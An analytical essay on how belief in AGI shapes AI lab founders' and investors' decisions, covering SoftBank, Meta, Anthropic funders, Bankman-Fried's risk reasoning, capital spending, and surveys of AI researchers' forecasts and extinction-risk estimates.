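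Warning about AI while racing to build it is contradictory only if the argument for building it is wrong. Someone who accepts that argument can do both without hypocrisy, as a country can fear nuclear weapons and still acquire them. Critics are right that Anthropic weakened its pledges, but it didn't do so quietly, since it announced the change on its own website.

Amodei's essay of 30 November answered the same charges. He admitted that Anthropic had made many mistakes but thought that its record "validates the overall strategy". He wrote that the company had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The early Claude, Mythos and the Pentagon dispute support this claim, but the Claude 3 Opus release and the abandoned pause do not. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't.

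Amodei also wrote that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise constrains Anthropic even less than the one it removed in February, because Amodei did not specify what evidence would lead the company to stop.

### Safe Superintelligence and xAI

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that the company would sell nothing until it had built safe superintelligence. This plan addresses Matuschak's objection about incentives better than Anthropic's does, because a company without customers does not have to rush out a model to please them. Giving up sales is also costly, although the investors bear most of that cost. In 2025 Sutskever also turned down Meta's offer to buy the company. An owner who wanted only money might have accepted it, unless he expected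 the price to rise.

A company that releases nothing has little influence on how others behave, so the argument for founding one depends almost entirely on it building AI before others do. Outsiders also cannot check how careful it is. In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had become more open to releasing AI gradually, partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it.

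Musk started xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months. The same fear led him to do both. Signing required nothing of him, and a pause by the leading companies would have benefited a new competitor. He later said xAI would pursue safety by building an AI that tried to discover the truth about the universe, and that such an AI would want to preserve humanity because people are interesting. Most of the work in this approach is making an AI reliably care about such things.

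xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 AI Safety Index and received a failing grade, which suggests that it has not built AI carefully. Anthropic came first with a C+, scoring 2.66 to xAI's 0.65, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Tegmark, who chairs the institute, nevertheless signed the statement calling Anthropic unsafe, which is compatible with the ranking because even the safest AI company may be dangerous.

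The argument for founding Anthropic depends on it being much safer than whichever company would otherwise win. Being safer than xAI is easy, but OpenAI is a more likely winner, and it scored higher than Anthropic on risk assessment, one of the index's six categories. The smaller the actual safety gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, the less Anthropic has to speed up AI development to do more harm than good.

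## How investors with and without AGI convictions have spent

Investors funded xAI and Safe Superintelligence, as they have almost every frontier lab. Some say that AGI matters more than anything else, while others dismiss the idea or rarely mention it, so we can compare believers with non-believers in the same position. If belief causes risk-taking, believers should spend more, spend earlier, or accept worse odds than non-believers with similar resources.

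### Masayoshi Son's bet on OpenAI

Masayoshi Son founded SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, and still owns about a third of it. He wants to create "artificial super intelligence" (ASI), which he defines as AI 10,000 times smarter than people. "I was born to realize ASI," he told shareholders in June 2024, according to Fortune (2024). He called all his earlier investments, from Uber to Alibaba, a "warm-up".

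SoftBank invested $2.2 billion in OpenAI in the year to March 2025 and then agreed to invest up to $40 billion more. SoftBank Group explained in its annual report that it was pursuing a mission to realise ASI and considered OpenAI the company closest to AGI. By November 2026 it had committed $64.6 billion for about 13% of OpenAI. To help pay for its OpenAI investment, SoftBank sold its Nvidia shares for $5.8 billion in October 2025. Son later said he hadn't wanted to sell a single share.

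Son also had a commercial reason to invest. In June 2025 he told shareholders that he wanted SoftBank to become the biggest platform provider for ASI within ten years. Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank aims to become top ‘artificial super intelligence’ platform provider* (2025) reports that he compared this to today's dominant technology platforms, whose markets are "winner takes all". Someone who expects a monopoly on an extremely valuable product has reason to invest even without a sense of destiny, but must still believe that the product is possible.

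The bet has had mixed results so far. SoftBank lost ¥1.1 trillion, about $7 billion, between July and September 2026, according to Gulf Times' *Tech investor SoftBank Group logs $7bn quarterly net loss* (2026). In the same quarter a year earlier, it had made ¥2.5 trillion because its OpenAI shares had risen in value. 凤凰网's *软银第二季度净亏损约70亿美元，数据中心预付款与融资成本双重承压* (2026), which relays a Reuters report in Chinese, attributes $3.7 billion of losses to advance payments for data centre equipment that SoftBank no longer wanted after its plans changed. SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said competition for power equipment was so fierce that the company had bought it before settling the specifications. SoftBank may get up to $2.1 billion back as rebates on future purchases.

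The borrowing is more dangerous than the wasted equipment. SoftBank raised a record $56.5 billion in that quarter, and its financing costs more than doubled to ¥462 billion. Singh points out in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* that SoftBank values its OpenAI holding at $99.6 billion, has a $10 billion loan with safeguards tied to those shares, and is building data centres that it expects OpenAI to use. If OpenAI failed, SoftBank would lose an investment, part of its ability to borrow and a major customer at once. Son would lose a large part of his fortune, but other shareholders and lenders would bear most of the loss.

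Son made enormous bets long before he talked about ASI. He lost most of his fortune in the dot-com crash. In 2017 he launched the Vision Fund, worth nearly $100 billion, and justified it by predicting the singularity within about 30 years. The fund then put much of its money into ride-hailing and other consumer businesses. SoftBank also spent billions on the office-rental company WeWork, which Son called a mistake and a "very harsh lesson", according to Fortune (2023). Office rental has little to do with superintelligence, so calling such investments a warm-up looks like rationalisation after the event. Son's appetite for risk probably explains the size of his bets, and his belief in ASI helps explain why the latest one is on OpenAI.

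It is also uncertain whether Son used some of the religious language that people attribute to him. The Standard's *Talk of a bubble is blasphemy against AI says SoftBanks Son* quotes him in June 2026 as calling bubble talk both "blasphemy" and "an insult". DealStreetAsia's *SoftBank's Son calls talk of a bubble an 'insult to AI'* gives the same sentence with "insult" but not "blasphemy". Constantin's (2026) *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous"* reports that by October he was also warning of danger. SoftBank was still borrowing to invest a month later.

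### Zuckerberg's couple of hundred billion

In September 2025 Zuckerberg said on a podcast that "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a higher risk in building too slowly. He argued that if superintelligence was possible in three years and Meta built as though it would take five, the company would miss the most important technology in history. Fortune (2025) reports that Meta had committed at least $600 billion to American data centres and business operations through 2028.

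Meta spent about $72 billion on capital projects in 2025 and expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026. The two-year total is more than $200 billion, about the amount Zuckerberg had said he could bear to waste. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta's free cash flow, the cash left from its operations after capital spending, fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue rose 26%, and Zuckerberg said, "Our investments are paying off." But Meta released its first frontier model only in October, after the quarter had ended, so the growth must have come mostly from its existing advertising business.

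Zuckerberg's argument works even for someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon. Suppose building too much would cost Meta $200 billion and being unprepared for superintelligence would cost it $1 trillion. If p is the chance that superintelligence arrives soon, Meta should build when p × 1,000 is greater than (1 − p) × 200, or when p is above one in six. A chief executive who put the chance at only 20% would still build, so huge spending is poor evidence that a company's leader confidently expects superintelligence soon.

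The calculation also depends on who is paying. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes but owns only about 13% of its shares, so he would bear around $26 billion of a $200 billion loss. Meta also lost more than $70 billion on virtual reality after he decided that people would live and work in a "metaverse", and Gerut reports that it is now moving some of that investment to AI. Like Son, he seems to bet heavily on whatever he thinks comes next.

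### A hedge fund built on a forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner tied his investments to AGI more directly than almost anyone else. He worked for Bankman-Fried's charitable fund and then for OpenAI, which fired him in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that AGI was plausible by 2027 and would set off an international race. He then started a hedge fund with the same name to invest in companies he expected to benefit from AGI. He hired Carl Shulman, who had questioned Legg's forecast in 2009, to direct its research.

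The fund returned 439% in the first half of 2026 and at one point managed more than $20 billion, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Much of this came from leverage, which means investing borrowed money along with its own. A fund that borrows two dollars for every dollar of its own triples its gains and losses, so it loses 60% when the shares it holds fall 20%. Its lenders may then issue margin calls, demanding more money or forcing it to sell.

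AI shares fell suddenly in July, and the banks made their margin calls. The fund sold about $16 billion of shares to Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, in less than 24 hours. It kept its private investments, including about $5 billion of Anthropic shares. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that the fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September. After the 439% gain in the first half, $100 invested at the start of January had become $539 by the end of June, and the third-quarter loss reduced it to about $189. Someone who invested at the end of June lost almost two thirds of their money.

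The fall in share prices didn't disprove Aschenbrenner's forecast. He could have been right about AGI and still gone bankrupt, because a temporary fall in prices can wipe out a leveraged investor. Conviction may have made him underestimate this danger, but many traders without strong convictions about the future also borrow too much. After July he told investors that he would try harder to avoid catastrophic losses, and he remained very positive about Anthropic at its offering price. He changed how much risk he took without changing his belief, so that belief alone can't have determined it.

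### How venture capital rewards long shots

Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), raised more than $15 billion for new funds in January 2026, with AI as a main theme. It has backed OpenAI, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Mistral, which have incompatible plans. Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence wants to build superintelligence before selling anything, while Mensch of Mistral thinks AGI is a religious fantasy. Because it has backed both, a16z can profit whichever of them is right. Son and Aschenbrenner were far less protected against being wrong.

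Venture firms also have a financial reason to make risky bets. They typically keep about 20% of the profits on their clients' money and bear very little of the losses. Suppose a firm invests $100 million of that money in a company that is equally likely to return $190 million or nothing. The investment loses $5 million on average, but the firm gets $18 million if it succeeds and pays nothing if it fails. On average, the firm makes $9 million and its clients lose $14 million. In practice, firms usually calculate profits across a whole fund, and a firm that keeps losing money will struggle to raise another. Even so, a venture capitalist who doesn't share the beliefs in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* could accept worse odds than the clients would.

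Andreessen is also enthusiastic about technologies other than AI. In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, his firm a16z raised $4.5 billion to invest in cryptocurrency. His belief in technology in general may explain why he is an investor, but it explains little about how he divides the money among technologies.

### Money from people who feared extinction

Some of the earliest large funders of frontier labs were afraid of AI. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that gives away most of its money on behalf of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years. In explaining the grant, the foundation emphasised influence over OpenAI's approach to safety and governance more than the work the money would pay for. The foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the partnership.

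Open Philanthropy's $30 million was more than a fifth of the roughly $135 million that OpenAI received in donations as a nonprofit, though it must have looked marginal beside the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI's founders had announced. A foundation that wanted to make AI safer thus did a good deal to keep OpenAI going before Microsoft invested. It had no shares and could make no profit, so greed can't explain the grant. But the decision involved personal ties. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky lived with Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and was engaged to his sister Daniela, who later helped found Anthropic.

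When the Amodeis left OpenAI, the same circle funded their new company, Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype and later co-founded two organisations that study existential risk, led its first funding round of $124 million in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part. In April 2022, when Anthropic still had no product, it raised another $580 million, of which $500 million came from the companies of Bankman-Fried, who identified with effective altruism. His companies had provided about 70% of the money raised in the two rounds.

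Belief almost certainly affected who invested in Anthropic. These funders had worried about AI for years, and they found the company through people who shared the worry. Unlike Open Philanthropy in 2017, they could expect a return, but few ordinary investors would have put $500 million into such an unproven company. It is less clear how much difference their money made, because Google invested about $300 million within a year and Amazon promised up to $4 billion in September 2023. Without the believers, Anthropic might have started smaller and grown a year or two later.

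Fear of AI led Tallinn both to fund Anthropic and to call for a pause. In March 2023 he signed the same pause letter as Musk, which an organisation Tallinn co-founded had published, although he owned part of Anthropic, which would have had to consider pausing. The argument for founding Anthropic also applies to funding it, as does the objection that it added a competitor to the race.

Commercial investors have since put in far more money than effective altruists did, but the believers mattered because they invested early. Thiel's investment in DeepMind also came before most investors were interested, though his motives are less clear. Later investors could judge working products and paying customers instead of arguments about the future of humanity.

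### Bankman-Fried and the double-or-nothing bet

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research. When he was a student, the longtermist philosopher MacAskill encouraged him to earn money so that he could give it away. Bankman-Fried's reasoning is a clear example of how a moral theory can permit extreme risks.

Bankman-Fried's argument begins with expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. A risk-neutral person cares only about expected value and so would swap $1 million for a coin flip between nothing and slightly more than $2 million. Most people would refuse, because a second million improves a life much less than the first. Bankman-Fried thought this was a bad reason for a donor to refuse, because if a charity can protect one child with a malaria net, a thousand times the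 money protects about a thousand children.

In March 2022, on the podcast *Conversations with Tyler*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Bankman-Fried said he would, after checking that the second Earth would really add value. Cowen then asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so a risk-neutral person would always play again.

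| Rounds | Chance of having anything left | What a survivor has | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 times the stake | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 times | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 times | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | about 1 million times | 1.49 |

After ten rounds the game is worth 1.22 times the original stake on average, but the player has only a 0.12% chance of having anything left. The whole average comes from the one outcome in which the player wins every round. Someone who never stops playing is certain to lose everything eventually. Cowen suggested that playing repeatedly would lead Bankman-Fried into nonexistence, and Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence" instead.

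Professional gamblers often avoid this trap with the Kelly criterion, a formula for the fraction of their money to bet to make it grow fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning, the fraction is 0.51 − 0.49, or 2%. Bankman-Fried knew the rule and rejected it. In a Twitter thread in December 2020, he imagined having $100,000 and a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times whatever he bet. The Kelly bet is about $10,000, but he would have bet something like $50,000, because he thought the value of money to him was closer to linear.

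The argument has several weaknesses even on its own terms. The best charities can use only so much money, so the tenth billion does less good than the first. A donor who loses everything also loses the chance to help later. Bankman-Fried was also risking the money of FTX's customers, who had deposited it for safekeeping and had not been asked whether they accepted that risk.

FTX collapsed in November 2022 after Alameda had spent billions of dollars of customers' deposits. A year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda and dated him, testified that he would happily flip a coin if tails would destroy the world and heads would make it more than twice as good. She also said he thought that rules against lying and stealing did not fit his utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whatever produces the most good. This is strong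 evidence that the philosophy affected him, because he said these things in private to someone who already worked for him. But Ellison was cooperating with prosecutors in the hope of a lighter sentence.

The trial also revealed more ordinary motives. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried gave himself a 5% chance of becoming president of the United States. He thought his messy hair was valuable to his image, and he swapped a luxury company car for a Toyota. FTX paid for celebrity endorsements, political donations and expensive property in the Bahamas. When Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison in March 2024, he concluded that Bankman-Fried had wanted political power and influence. Bankman-Fried had already undermined the philosophical explanation days after FTX collapsed, when the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him whether his talk of ethics was mostly a front. He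 said yes, though he added that this wasn't all of it.

He probably believed much of it. His charitable fund put AI first among its interests, and in September 2022 it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its estimates of AI's timing and dangers. Someone who wanted only a respectable reason to invest would not pay people to argue against it. But risk neutrality and ambition were both reasons to make enormous bets, and utilitarianism, as he understood it, gave him no firm reason to stop when the bets required fraud.

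Sam Bankman-Fried's investment in Anthropic was one of his best. FTX's bankruptcy managers sold the stake, originally about 8% of the company, for around $1.3 billion in 2024, which helped to repay customers. If later fundraising had reduced it to 2%, it would have been worth $30 billion at Anthropic's offering price. The investment's success does not vindicate him, because, as the judge who sentenced him, Lewis Kaplan, said, a thief who takes the loot to Las Vegas and wins doesn't deserve a shorter sentence.

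Expected-value reasoning doesn't always favour reckless bets on AI. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the colonisation of space by more than 10 million years. He used the same arithmetic as Bankman-Fried, but he thought safety should come first because the future was so valuable.

### Large spenders who don't preach AGI

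Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that companies claiming to have reached AGI were doing "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He said he would be more impressed if the world economy grew by 10% a year. He also expected the industry to build too many data centres and looked forward to renting some of them cheaply in 2027 and 2028. Microsoft nevertheless plans to spend about $170 billion on capital projects in 2026. It first backed OpenAI largely because it feared falling behind Google.

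Amazon is the largest spender. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has called AI a once-in-a-lifetime business opportunity, and usually defends the spending by pointing to customers who are waiting for computing capacity. But Amazon has a team with "AGI" in its name, so Jassy is better described as agnostic about AGI than sceptical. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and in February 2026 it agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. Both companies rent Amazon's computers, so it can make money from them without deciding which has the right idea about superintelligence.

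Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2023 that AGI could arrive within five years if it meant passing the tests that people take. He has dismissed grander ideas, joking in early 2026 that a "God AI" might arrive on a biblical timescale. Nvidia has committed up to $10 billion to Anthropic and $30 billion to OpenAI, and 凤凰网 reports that it also promised $3 billion to SoftBank's data centre developer. All three use or plan to use Nvidia's chips, so some of the money will come back as sales, which gives Nvidia a good reason to invest even if Huang doubts the grander ideas about AGI.

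Mensch is the clearest nonbeliever in AGI, but he also spends the least. According to Hogg, he and his co-founders started Mistral after ChatGPT inspired them to make a similar product for the French market. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion, mostly from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Meta spends that much on capital projects in about five days. We can't tell whether Mensch would build on an American scale if he had the money, or whether investors offer more to founders who promise AGI.

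### Does belief predict who spends most?

The four largest spenders will put more than $720 billion into capital projects in 2026, nearly three times what they spent in 2024, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and puts the total at up to $828 billion. Most of this is for data centres and chips, though SpaceX also needs equipment for rockets and satellites.

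| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | As a share of 2025 sales | What its leader says about AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 31% | Jassy talks mostly about customers |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | 51% | Sundar Pichai expects it some time after 2030 |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | 56% | Nadella dismisses claims to have reached it |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | 72% | Zuckerberg is trying to build superintelligence |
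| SpaceX | Up to $88 billion | Several times its sales | Musk says the singularity has begun |

The two most outspoken believers in AGI spend the least in dollars, so belief seems to predict lower spending, but they spend the most relative to sales. Comparing spending with sales seems fairer, since a bigger company can afford more. However, Amazon's spending looks modest by that measure because its sales include a vast amount of low-profit retail. Amazon's spending is about 160% of the cash its operations produced in 2025, while Meta's is about 125%, which suggests that Amazon, the agnostic, is taking the larger risk.

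Founder control makes the comparison still harder to interpret. Musk and Zuckerberg have enough votes to ignore other shareholders, while Jassy and Nadella are professional managers whom a board can replace. Founders with secure jobs may spend more of their companies' money on everything, which would produce the same ranking even if nobody believed in AGI. Five companies are too few to separate the effect of founder control from that of belief in AGI.

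### Rivalry, customers, debt and spare cash

Fear of falling behind can lead companies without AGI convictions to spend like those that have them. In July 2024 Pichai told investors that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Zuckerberg made the same argument about superintelligence 14 months later. A company that owns a search engine or a cloud business has a great deal to lose if a competitor's AI becomes much better, even if that AI never resembles a human mind. To spend for this reason, a company needs to believe only that AI might be very useful.

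Companies also spend to meet customer demand. Alphabet's cloud revenue rose 82% in the quarter it reported in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants' $724 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry* (2026). A company whose sales are growing that fast would build more data centres whatever it believed about AGI. Demand explains spending well at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which rent computing to others, but less well at Meta, which uses most of its computers itself. Some of the demand comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it partly depends on the convictions of the people who fund them.

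Debt has made the spending easier. In October 2025 Meta sold $30 billion of bonds, and investors offered to buy about four times that amount. Cheap borrowing lets a company build more than it could pay for from its income, but doesn't explain why it chooses to build data centres. SoftBank's experience also shows that cheap borrowing doesn't last forever.

Large technology companies may also have had few better uses for their cash. They were earning more than they could spend on their existing businesses, and regulators had become wary of letting them buy competitors. This explanation was good in 2023 but is much weaker now. In the third quarter of 2026, four of the five companies, all except Microsoft, spent more on capital projects than their operations earned, and a company that borrows to build can't be doing it only to use up spare cash.

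Rivalry and demand probably explain most of the spending by investors who are agnostic about AGI. But OpenAI and Anthropic created much of that rivalry and demand, and people who believed in AGI funded both companies in their early years. Belief in AGI could therefore have had a large effect on total spending, even though most of the money came from companies whose leaders didn't need to hold that belief.

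### Circular forecasts and circular money

Some forecasters treat corporate spending as evidence that AGI is near, since companies would not risk hundreds of billions of dollars without good reason. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call this the "market weight signal" in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, and take it seriously because the companies have "skin in the game". The largest project of the 1980s AI boom, an attempt to write common sense down as rules, received about $500 million over a decade, whereas four technology companies were spending more than $300 billion a year when the review appeared. The current boom is far bigger, although this comparison exaggerates the difference by setting one project against a whole industry's construction spending.

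The review then gives three reasons to doubt the signal. The companies that invest the most are often the ones making the boldest forecasts, so "corporate forecasts and capital allocation reinforce each other" and are not independent evidence. Fear of a competitor getting there first and a shortage of comparably attractive investments could also explain the spending. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the review's first draft, with human researchers directing and checking it. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and the argument doesn't flatter those companies.

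An investor might value OpenAI's shares highly because its leaders expect AGI soon. OpenAI can then cite the investment as a sign that informed people agree with it. Neither step adds evidence about the technology, so another investor who treats the forecast and the investment as separate reasons to expect AGI soon is counting the same opinion twice.

SoftBank and OpenAI have a financial version of this circle. SoftBank's purchases help raise the price of OpenAI's shares, which increases SoftBank's reported profit and makes it easier to borrow. It can use the borrowed money to buy more shares and build data centres for OpenAI. OpenAI's latest funding round values it at $1.25 trillion, according to people who spoke to Reuters. Son's bet will look very good if that price holds, but the price partly reflects how much he and a few others have been willing to pay.

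Circular reasoning can still have a true conclusion. AI companies use the money to buy computers and train better models, and ordinary customers pay for the results. Those sales are independent evidence that the models are useful, but weaker evidence that they are worth what investors have paid. Melissa Otto, an S&P Global analyst whom Gerut quotes, expects capital spending across the industry to rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027. Sales will have to grow very quickly to justify that spending.

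The cycle can also reverse, because falling share prices make it harder to borrow and build. In late October 2026, worries about AI spending and a bad forecast from the chipmaker Intel helped cut the value of the Nasdaq 100 companies by more than $1 trillion in one day. SoftBank's shares had lost nearly half their value since early June. The economist Aleksandar Tomic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if the technology companies sneezed, "the rest of the market would catch pneumonia". Heavy borrowing could raise costs for other businesses. Millions of Americans also own these shares through funds that track the whole market, whatever they think about AGI.

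## Surveys, interviews and fieldwork on what people in AI believe

Son, Musk and Amodei get attention partly because they say striking things about AI, so their beliefs may not be typical of the industry. If selection brings believers to the top, these convictions should be more common among AI leaders than among their employees, other researchers and other rich people.

AI leaders' beliefs are hard to check because leaders seldom answer surveys. For *A class for itself?* (2021), Brockmann, Drews and Torpey approached everyone on *Forbes* magazine's 2017 list of the 100 richest people in technology. They got one interview, so they studied what these people had written instead.

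### What rich people in technology write

Thirty of the 100 had a verified Twitter account in English. Brockmann and colleagues collected 49,790 of their tweets and the same number from random American users, and counted words from several lists. The rich used words about merit in about twice as many tweets (4,633 against 2,267) and wrote more cheerfully about the future. But the list of merit words includes "value", "plus" and "great", and "great" was one of the two words the rich used most. The count would therefore include tweets that aren't about merit, such as "great quarter, team".

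Comparing them with other rich people is more useful, since both groups can afford help with their writing. Seventeen of the 100 had signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half of one's wealth, and had explained why in a public letter. They were no more likely than other signatories to promise to make the world a better place, and they used religious words about half as often. This is only slight evidence against comparing Silicon Valley to a religion, because a list of conventional religious words would miss a chant of "Feel the AGI!" and the letters are about charity rather than business.

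Brockmann and colleagues reject the idea that the 100 people they studied are hypocrites and see "real, often missionary devotion" to their causes, but counting words in tweets can't establish that the devotion is sincere. The study also offers little evidence about views on AGI, because the tweets date from before ChatGPT and many of the 100 made their money from hardware or games.

### Founders, florists and students

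A survey on politics provides better evidence about selection. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018), Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra contacted 4,245 founders and chief executives in February 2017, all listed in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. The 691 who answered (16%) were typically millionaires whose companies had around 100 employees, but they were much less powerful than the head of a frontier lab.

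Three quarters of the entrepreneurs had supported Hillary Clinton for president. 82% favoured universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes, and 82% thought the government should make it easier to fire workers. Asked to choose among four combinations of views, 60% chose taxing the wealthy to fund social programmes while not regulating business tightly, compared with 35% of Democratic donors and 21% of Republican donors. Fewer than a quarter of the entrepreneurs agreed with a description of libertarian philosophy, compared with 44% of Democrats in the general public. Barbrook and Cameron's "Californian Ideology" therefore describes these entrepreneurs' view of regulators well, but not their view of the welfare state.

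Founders have a financial reason to dislike regulation, so Broockman and colleagues tested whether they applied the same principle where they had nothing to gain. They asked half of the respondents whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares at busy times, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Among the entrepreneurs, 93% said Uber's pricing was fair and 96% said the florists' was, while most of the public thought the florists were being unfair. If founders were only rationalising their own interests, they should have been less willing to defend the florists. They could still have started with a self-interested opinion and later turned it into a general principle, but this is one of the few direct tests of rationalisation among technology founders.

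The researchers also surveyed students at Stanford, which produces more founders of technology companies than any other American university. Computer science students were already less keen on regulation than other college-educated Democrats, by a wider margin than biology students were. Both groups were very liberal on other issues. Students have no companies to protect, so the results are consistent with the industry attracting people who already hold these views. But computer science students may already be thinking about their future wealth, as Broockman and colleagues acknowledge, or may have picked up their views from classmates.

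This survey shows that selection can fill an industry with people who share an outlook. Nobody in it answered a question about AGI, so it doesn't show whether the same happened with belief in AGI. Such views can also change, as when Musk and Andreessen both supported Donald Trump in 2024.

### AI researchers on AGI

AI researchers answer surveys more often than billionaire AI leaders do. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. The paper analysed answers from 327 active researchers, about 5% of those eligible.

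Respondents were divided over AGI, with 58% agreeing that understanding its potential development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for the field, and 57% that recent large models were significant steps towards it. The organisers deliberately left AGI undefined, so respondents who agreed may have had different things in mind. Many more, 73%, thought that automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Of all respondents, 23% thought this plausible but did not consider AGI a priority.

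The respondents seem to have differed most from the frontier labs over scaling, the strategy of improving AI by using more computing power and data. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP. Sutskever had been arguing since 2017 that computing power was what limited progress, and OpenAI and Anthropic had organized their work around this view. The survey statement was extreme, and some people at those companies might have rejected it too, but the result suggests that the labs' leaders held a minority opinion in their field before they became famous for it. Either people with that opinion founded the labs, or those who tried scaling early saw evidence that others had not.

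Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how their peers would answer. Respondents guessed that 47% would agree with the claim about scaling, nearly three times the true figure. Their guesses about AGI were roughly right.

A larger survey in 2023 covered 2,778 AI researchers. As Sarma and colleagues summarise it, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the same survey a year earlier, the median was 2060. The organisers asked other respondents when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the date for a 50% chance was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled forecast and were reacting to how the question was worded.

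Amodei thought in 2024 that such machines could arrive as early as 2026, and Legg had long expected AGI by about 2028. AI leaders thus expected AGI much sooner than the typical researcher did. This is consistent with selection, but also with leaders having seen unreleased models or having something to sell. Many researchers have probably changed their minds since they answered in 2023. Sarma and colleagues report newer forecasts from a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute panel that included experts. Its median member predicted that by 2040 AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century", which is a big claim but smaller than what most leaders of frontier labs say.

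### How many researchers fear extinction

The most quoted result from these surveys is that AI researchers put the risk of human extinction at 5%. Fortune (2026) gives the figures for 2022. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives one of the figures for 2023 and describes what happened when the organisers of a Harvard event on AI put a similar question to the audience. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, gives another 2023 figure.

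| Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 | Extinction or a similarly severe outcome | Median 5% |
| AI researchers, 2022 | The same, through losing control of AI | Median 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction risk within 100 years | Mean 14.4% |
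| Audience at Harvard | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |

The mean for 2023 is three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. Campaigners can therefore accurately cite either 5% as the typical researcher's answer or 16% as the average. The Harvard audience's answers show how much results depend on who is surveyed, since people who choose to spend an evening on whether AI will kill everyone are more likely to think it might. The slightly different wording and the advances in AI during the two years between the surveys may also explain some of the difference.

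Asking people for a probability of extinction may itself encourage them to take it seriously. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey that asked researchers to describe their worries in their own words. They tended to mention misinformation, job losses and surveillance, and few mentioned extinction. The headline exaggerates the finding, since someone can worry mostly about surveillance and still think there is a 5% chance of extinction. But the survey suggests that most researchers don't think of extinction until somebody asks about it.

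Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. The experts who were least worried also knew the least about such ideas. Field suggests explaining the ideas better, but people who find a danger implausible have little reason to study it, so their doubt may explain why they know less.

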